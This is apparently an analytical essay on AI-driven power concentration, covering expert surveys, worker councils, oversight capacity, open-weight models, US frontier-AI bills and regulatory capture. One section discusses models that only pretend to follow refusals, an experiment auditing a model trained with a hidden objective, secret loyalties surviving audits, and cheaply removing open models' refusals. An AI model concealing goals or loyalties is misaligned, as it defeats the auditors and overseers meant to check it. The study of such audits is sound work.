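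Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly. They disagree both with people who think superintelligence will remove every obstacle and with people who treat today's institutions as fixed. AI may speed up drug discovery, for example, but clinical trials will still take years. They think the next question should be how to make trials faster. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* similarly criticizes writers who expect AI simply to dissolve human institutions.

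The "normal technology" view's account of AI research matters most for extreme power concentration, since AI that improved itself could give one developer a lasting lead. Its proponents see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones. When they had leading agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected every paper. In an online note, Narayanan predicts that people will keep doing the work that nobody can define precisely enough to hand over to AI. This would slow progress, but it would also keep people involved at enough points to stay in control. He accepts that fully automated self-improvement could change this. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, also says the "normal technology" view holds only until a break of this kind occurs.

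The history of computing supports them on pace, since computers changed middle management much more slowly and unevenly than Leavitt and Whisler had forecast.

Of the three theories, slower change would most weaken the coup theory, because an army would have to hand over much of its work before AI could replace it, and a slow handover would give other people time to notice. It would weaken the theory of gradual disempowerment much less, since gradual disempowerment is slow by definition.

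Bottlenecks also give power to the people who control them. *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy* (Neely, 2026), a consultant's short reply that mostly agrees with the essay, distinguishes approval rules that exist for good reasons from those kept out of habit. Neely concedes that organizations that redesign their rules quickly may break controls they later wish they had kept, but thinks doing nothing is not neutral, because the tools arrive anyway. Neely also thinks the speed of institutional change is the only part of AI adoption that leaders control. If so, the reinforcement hypothesis suggests that leaders will first remove the rules that constrain them, whether or not those rules protect anyone else.

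Later that month, Williams replied to sceptics in general, broadly sympathizing with them but pointing out that their best arguments dispute only the speed and scale of change, not its direction. Forecasters have also been too cautious before. In a 2022 tournament, a group of forecasters with strong track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of achieving a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it did so in July 2025. Williams also cites an assessment by the evaluator METR that Anthropic's models had improved at nearly twice their previous rate since October 2025, and that AI itself was probably responsible for most of the current acceleration. This suggests that bottlenecks are weaker inside AI companies than in hospitals or government offices, although AI is not yet improving itself without people.

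*AI is not a normal technology* (theahura, 2026), a blog post responding to the earlier version of the argument, says the whole dispute comes down to whether AI can eventually do everything a person can. Companies could pay people to record themselves doing any remaining task and then train AI on the recordings. That might work for tasks people can demonstrate, but it would not replace a vote or a jury's verdict, which counts only because a person gives it. People could keep that kind of influence even if AI did all the paid work, as long as the law still required their decision and the powerful still obeyed it.

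### How 272 experts rated power centralization

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a late-2025 survey in which 272 experts rated 24 risks over the next five years. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. Power centralization scored 3.47 out of 5 for severity, the fourth-highest score, but the top five scores ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49, so their exact order means little.

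| Risk | Chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practices continue | Chance with practical, cost-effective countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The 95% confidence interval for power centralization was wide, from 12.1% to 24.8%. When the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included power centralization, second only to weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%). If everyone had chosen at random, 12.5% would have included each risk.

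The 18% figure is not an estimate of the chance of extreme power concentration, because the category also covered the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and greater inequality. Both could become much worse without anyone gaining lasting control. "Catastrophic" could mean global democratic collapse or more than $100 billion in financial losses. If a dominant AI company overcharged customers by $25 billion a year, the losses could pass that threshold within five years, even if every government remained in place.

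The experts also rated severity only for risks in their own field. Those who study power centralization may understand it best, but they may also have chosen the subject because it already worried them. Saeri and colleagues say the percentages summarize what experts believe, not measured frequencies. The percentages are good evidence that many specialists take the risk seriously, but weak evidence of how likely it is.

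The experts expected countermeasures to cut the chance of catastrophe from power centralization by about two-fifths, and from competition by more than half. One expert called power centralization perhaps the "most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organizations that develop AI are often in the best position to capture its benefits. This argument is close to the reinforcement hypothesis, except that many leading developers were newcomers only a few years ago.

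## Which countermeasures the evidence supports

Any measure against concentrated power has to change who controls the technology, and it may simply transfer control to a new incumbent. The evidence that such measures work comes mostly from offices, factories and ordinary markets. For extreme power concentration, 80,000 Hours concludes that nobody yet knows what works, because so few people have tried anything. It knows of only a few dozen people working on the risk.

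### A say for workers in purchase and design

In the 1975 survey, cities whose departments designed their own programs tended to have systems that served top managers less. Giving staff a similar role might change who benefits from AI. Norwegian metalworkers sought such a role in the early 1970s, when their union began a project with the computer scientist Kristen Nygaard. Members at several factories, including the Kongsberg weapons plant, studied the systems their managers were planning and drew up their own demands. In 1975 the national union and employers' confederations signed an agreement that gave employees a right to information about new systems and a representative to deal with those systems.

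Similar projects followed in Sweden and Denmark. In the UTOPIA project, from 1981 to 1985, Nordic printing unions and researchers designed a system themselves instead of only negotiating over what employers bought. Typographers used cardboard and plywood mock-ups to try out ways of laying out newspaper pages. The Stockholm newspaper *Aftonbladet* tested part of the system, but the system never spread widely, and desktop publishing later took over much of the typographers' craft.

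These projects are good evidence that workers can help design usable systems, but much weaker evidence of a lasting power shift. Andersen and Kraemer (1994), in *Information Technology and Transitions in the Public Service*, found that Scandinavian employees had a right to information about new technology, but that employers still "have the last word". Workers and unions helped slow automation in government, although they generally supported it. In the United States, government staff could influence the look of a new system's screens and reports, but usually not whether their employer introduced it. Kraft and Bansler (1994), in *The Collective Resource Approach*, argued that the Scandinavian projects had changed little in ordinary workplaces.

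Sharing control can also strengthen whoever does the sharing. Danish municipalities got most of their computing from a joint centre, Kommunedata, which Andersen and Kraemer report employed about 1,500 computing professionals in 1986. The 275 municipalities had only 108 between them. A joint centre can afford specialists that a small town cannot, but the town then has hardly anyone who can question the centre's advice.

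Since 1972, German employers have needed the agreement of their works council, which employees elect, to introduce technology that monitors employees' behaviour or performance. Courts apply this rule to almost any system capable of such monitoring. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board decides. A 2021 reform made it easier for councils to bring in an expert on AI at the employer's expense.

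The right is limited. In January 2024 a Hamburg court refused to stop a company from letting its staff use ChatGPT. The monitoring rule did not apply because the staff used their own accounts, so the employer could not see what they did. A council also cannot veto a system merely because it will replace people. Fewer than one in ten eligible workplaces has a council, although those with one employ around two-fifths of the workforce.

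Some evidence suggests that works councils affect what employers buy. Genz, Bellmann and Matthes (2019), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, used a 2016 survey of German workplaces. Those with a council generally had less digital technology, but councils seemed to encourage it where many employees did physically demanding work. This pattern is consistent with councils slowing tools that threatened their members and welcoming ones that spared them physical strain. But workplaces with councils are larger and older on average, and statistical adjustments may not remove every such difference.

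Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023), in *The Impact of AI on the Workplace*, surveyed more than 5,000 workers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries. Workers whose employers consulted them about new technology were more likely to say that AI had improved their performance and working conditions. Consultation may not be the cause, because considerate employers may both consult workers and use AI in ways that improve their jobs. Workers can also be happier without having any more influence.

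Worker representation is still the best-supported way to limit power shifts inside a workplace, provided that representatives can block or delay an AI system. A right to be consulted does much less. The main danger is that representation may entrench existing staff. The young people whom firms have stopped hiring do not vote in works council elections, and a council could protect current employees by agreeing to let AI do the work of future recruits.

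### Equipping the people who check power

In the Irvine group's study of 42 cities, councils lost influence more often than they gained it. One remedy is to give legislatures, courts, auditors and unions their own AI systems.

Some legislatures, auditors, courts and unions have started using AI or learning about it. The US House of Representatives had 40 licences for the paid version of ChatGPT in 2023, and in September 2025 its leaders announced that up to 6,000 staff would get Microsoft's Copilot for a year. In Brazil, federal auditors use a program called Alice to scan public tenders for suspicious ones, and the Supreme Federal Court developed a program called Victor to sort appeals by legal issue. In December 2023 Microsoft agreed with the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, to teach union members about AI and pass their suggestions to AI developers.

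The number of licences in the House rose 150-fold, but this does not show whether Congress now wins more disputes with the president. A tool that summarizes documents also cannot help with documents an agency withholds. Alice addresses that problem better because it lets auditors review every tender, not just the cases someone has chosen to show them. That kind of access could have helped the Ombudsman investigate Robodebt.

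Andersen and Kraemer describe an older case in which Danish VAT auditors took portable computers into the companies they inspected. The auditors gained more control and had more direct contact with the companies. But they were tax officials checking private firms, so the government also became stronger. Equipping a parliament or an independent court would spread power more than equipping an agency that answers to a minister.

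Regulators need capacity as well as legal powers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that any requirement to assess models before release would constrain developers only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It suggests that the government could do the assessments itself because there are only about five frontier developers, and that it might do them faster and more independently than a new private industry could.

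A rough calculation with invented numbers supports this. If five developers each release four models a year, and each assessment takes ten people six weeks, that is 1,200 person-weeks of work, or about 26 full-time staff. Also testing the models that developers use only internally might triple that. Either number is small for a government, although specialists may be hard to hire because AI companies want them too.

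Giving overseers more AI may not help them catch up with the people they oversee, who can also buy it and usually have more money. It may also make overseers dependent on the companies they are supposed to check, as Congress would be if it needed Microsoft's software to investigate Microsoft. Legislatures and courts could reduce that risk by running open-weight models on their own computers.

### Limits on what AI will do for its controllers

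If AI replaces the soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, one response is to build AI that refuses too. Developers have published some principles of this kind. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company's models should behave, ruled out using them for mass surveillance or for eroding participation in civic processes. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs the model not to help anyone gain power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. It compares Claude to the many people whose cooperation such power grabs have always needed.

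These documents describe what the developers want, not what a model would do if its developer, or a government, retrained it to drop the rule. People planning a coup could also divide it into tasks that look harmless, such as choosing a convoy's route or drafting a speech, and give each to a separate copy of the model. An outsider who tests the public version learns little about a version made for an army.

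The wording of the limits matters too. A rule against only unlawful orders would probably not have stopped Robodebt, since the government did not concede that its method was unlawful until 2019. Such a rule would also miss much of the repression in dictatorships, which is often legal. A rule against illegitimate orders covers these cases, but someone has to decide which orders are illegitimate, and at present AI developers mostly do. The limits could therefore entrench AI companies by giving them a veto over what elected governments do. Limits set by a legislature would be easier to justify but would offer less protection if the legislature itself abuses its power.

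Refusals are also useless if a model only pretends to follow them. In the best-known experiment on finding concealed goals, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, failed.

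This is encouraging for audits with deep access and discouraging for audits from outside. But the test involved only one planted goal, unrelated to loyalty to a person, and a real plotter could train the model to evade known detection methods. 80,000 Hours considers audits and better security inside AI companies among the most promising measures, although it warns that secret loyalties might survive even rigorous testing and that people in authority might remove safeguards that become inconvenient.

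Several audits are better than one only if they fail for different reasons. Suppose each audit finds 60% of hidden loyalties. Two audits that fail independently would together find 84%, but two that use the same method may miss the same 40%.

Records of use are the least ambitious of these limits and probably the most practical. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. A record of who gave an agent its instructions and who changed its permissions would expose the quiet reconfiguration that Shariff worries about. It helps only if someone outside the chain of command can read it and nobody inside can edit it. If only managers control the records, they gain another way to watch staff.

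### Competition, interoperability and open-weight models

Wider access to AI would limit the power of the companies that supply it. Competition law is the traditional tool, but American courts have been reluctant to use its strongest remedy, breaking up companies. In 2025 a judge who had found that Google illegally monopolized online search declined to make it sell its browser, Chrome, and instead ordered it to share some data with rivals. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that another judge has since rejected a breakup of Google's advertising technology business.

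An older case suggests that milder remedies work where the dominant firm can't shut out competitors. In 1956, the US government settled a lawsuit against the telephone monopoly Bell by requiring it to license all its existing patents free of charge. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler, Nagler and colleagues, 2020) found that this led to a lasting increase in innovation, but only outside telecommunications. The free patents had no measurable effect within the industry, where Bell could still keep competitors from selling equipment.

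An open-weight model resembles a free patent because anyone may build on it. But running the model still requires chips and a data centre, and a few incumbents dominate both markets. The Bell case suggests that open models will spread power mainly among the companies that use AI, and will do less to help newcomers challenge those incumbents.

Interoperability, which lets customers move their data and programs between suppliers, addresses that weakness more directly. From January 2027, the EU's Data Act bars cloud companies from charging customers to switch. Similar rules could let a company move its AI agents, with their instructions and records, to another developer. Nobody can yet say how much this will help, because even without charges, staff may have to rewrite software to switch.

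Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, so they already give most customers a real alternative. The standard objection is that they also help people who would misuse them. A developer can cut off a customer who uses its closed model to attack a hospital's computers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A skilled user can also cheaply train away an open model's refusals.

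That objection applies to concentrated power as well as to crime. A ruler who wants an AI system that never refuses can remove the limits from an open-weight model, so open weights and limits on obedience are partly incompatible. A small company and a secret police force get access to the model at the same time, and the police force may have far more computers to run it on.

The case for open models depends on which danger seems greater. If the leading closed models are much more capable, the people who control them are the main threat, and open models help to contain it. If somewhat weaker models are enough to automate a police force, open models make local repression easier without doing much to limit the people who control the leading ones. One compromise is to delay the release of weights until others have had time to test the model and fix the flaws it could exploit. Interoperability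 has no comparable drawback, so it is the safer measure to start with.

### Who would gain authority under the American bills

The US government already exercises a good deal of control over advanced models. An executive order of 2 June 2026 stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Members of Congress from both parties asked for the department's legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (Office of Rep. Sam Liccardo, 2026).

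The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that this and other steps amount to a licensing system in practice. Conner (2026) pointed out in October, in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI*, that the administration had not published its framework, so it was unclear which models it covered. A secret rule gives great power to whoever applies it, because a company cannot show that officials have broken it. The bills before Congress should therefore be compared with this system, not with no regulation at all.

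*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals as they stood on 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
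| Main control | Power to block dangerous models, with no binding federal safety standards | Approval before release | Government safety standards, with power to block release |
| Limits on the pace of development | None | None | CAISI could require them |
| Sponsors | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican |

The FRONTIER Act gives private verifiers the largest role relative to the government. An Under Secretary of Commerce would license and oversee them, according to a summary of the July version (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). Developers would pay up to $1 million per violation per day. A year-long violation would cost up to $365 million, or about 0.7% of sales for a company that sells $50 billion a year, so the power to stop a model would probably matter more than the fines.

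The July version also let state attorneys general receive safety reports and enforce the penalties. That spreads authority beyond the president's administration, which is valuable if the administration is the most likely abuser. But the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supported the July version, noted that the bill would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure. The revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place.

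The MONITOR Act would give federal officials more power, because no model could be released without their approval. It would put something like the administration's current practice into law. This could restrain officials by making them follow public rules, but it would also make their veto permanent.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most power. Government evaluators would test models before a company used them, even internally. This matters because a secretly loyal model might do damage before any public release. The experiment with hidden goals suggests that auditors need this kind of inside access. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models improved and require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this as in effect letting CAISI ban fully automated AI research.

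This is the only one of the three bills that deals directly with the danger of a runaway lead, but its effect would depend on which developers it limits, and officials who can choose that can decide which company wins. Suppose one developer's models score 100 on a capability measure and a rival's score 50. If a limit lets both double each year, the leader's score stays twice the rival's. If it holds the leader to 50% growth a year while the rival doubles, the scores after two years are 225 and 200.

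The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt models, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. Until then, the government would have its strongest power without most of the standards meant to guide it, although the sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process" in the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

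All three bills share a weakness because the president can fire the Commerce Secretary. They could restrain an AI company that wanted too much power, but would do little to stop a president who did. The White House already has its own body for advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the Director of National Intelligence leads it. Sending evaluators' findings to Congress and the courts as well would be a stronger check.

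None of the bills is close to becoming law. Democrats will control both chambers from January, with 56 seats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). They would still need a few Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that end a filibuster, and many more to override a veto. Meanwhile, California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, emphasizes that the law's effect depends on choices the state is still making about implementation.

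### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that this was the normal result of regulation. Critics of AI laws fear that leading developers will support requirements that only they can afford. A $10 million audit would cost 0.05% of annual sales for a company that sells $20 billion a year, but 20% for one that sells $50 million.

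Something like this happened when the EU's privacy law came into force in 2018. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied more than 27,000 websites and their outside technology suppliers. Within a week, the websites' use of these suppliers for European visitors fell by 15%. The websites mostly kept the biggest suppliers, including Google, and concentration among suppliers rose by 17%. Most of the overall effect disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, which regulators watched most closely.

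Leading companies can also capture a law by weakening it. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make blocking a dangerous model legally harder. Hashim thought it looked as if Anthropic's business interests had won. A weak federal law may suit a leading company better than a strict one, especially if it prevents stricter laws later.

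Supporters of regulation reply that leaving companies alone also favours the incumbents. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, gives the example of social media, where Congress let technology companies regulate themselves. Lawmakers can also protect newcomers by limiting the costliest duties to the biggest developers, and the July version of the FRONTIER Act applied some duties only to "very large" ones. This is a good answer to the first kind of capture, since a start-up would not have to pay for the audit, but not to the second, because the biggest developers can still lobby to weaken the duties that apply to them.

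How auditors are chosen may matter more than either side acknowledges. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that supported the July bill, wants "a competitive market of independent verifiers", according to a statement on Capitol Releases. Competition can make auditors cheaper and better, but it can also reward the most lenient ones if developers choose and pay them.

In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired the firms that measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the legal limit, and the factories then polluted less.

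Pollution is much easier to measure than a model's hidden loyalties, and the experiment changed several things at once. Still, its evidence is stronger than the evidence for most proposals on AI, and all three bills could adopt the same arrangement for any outside auditors they use. The administration, by contrast, is leaving the choice of auditor to the companies. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.
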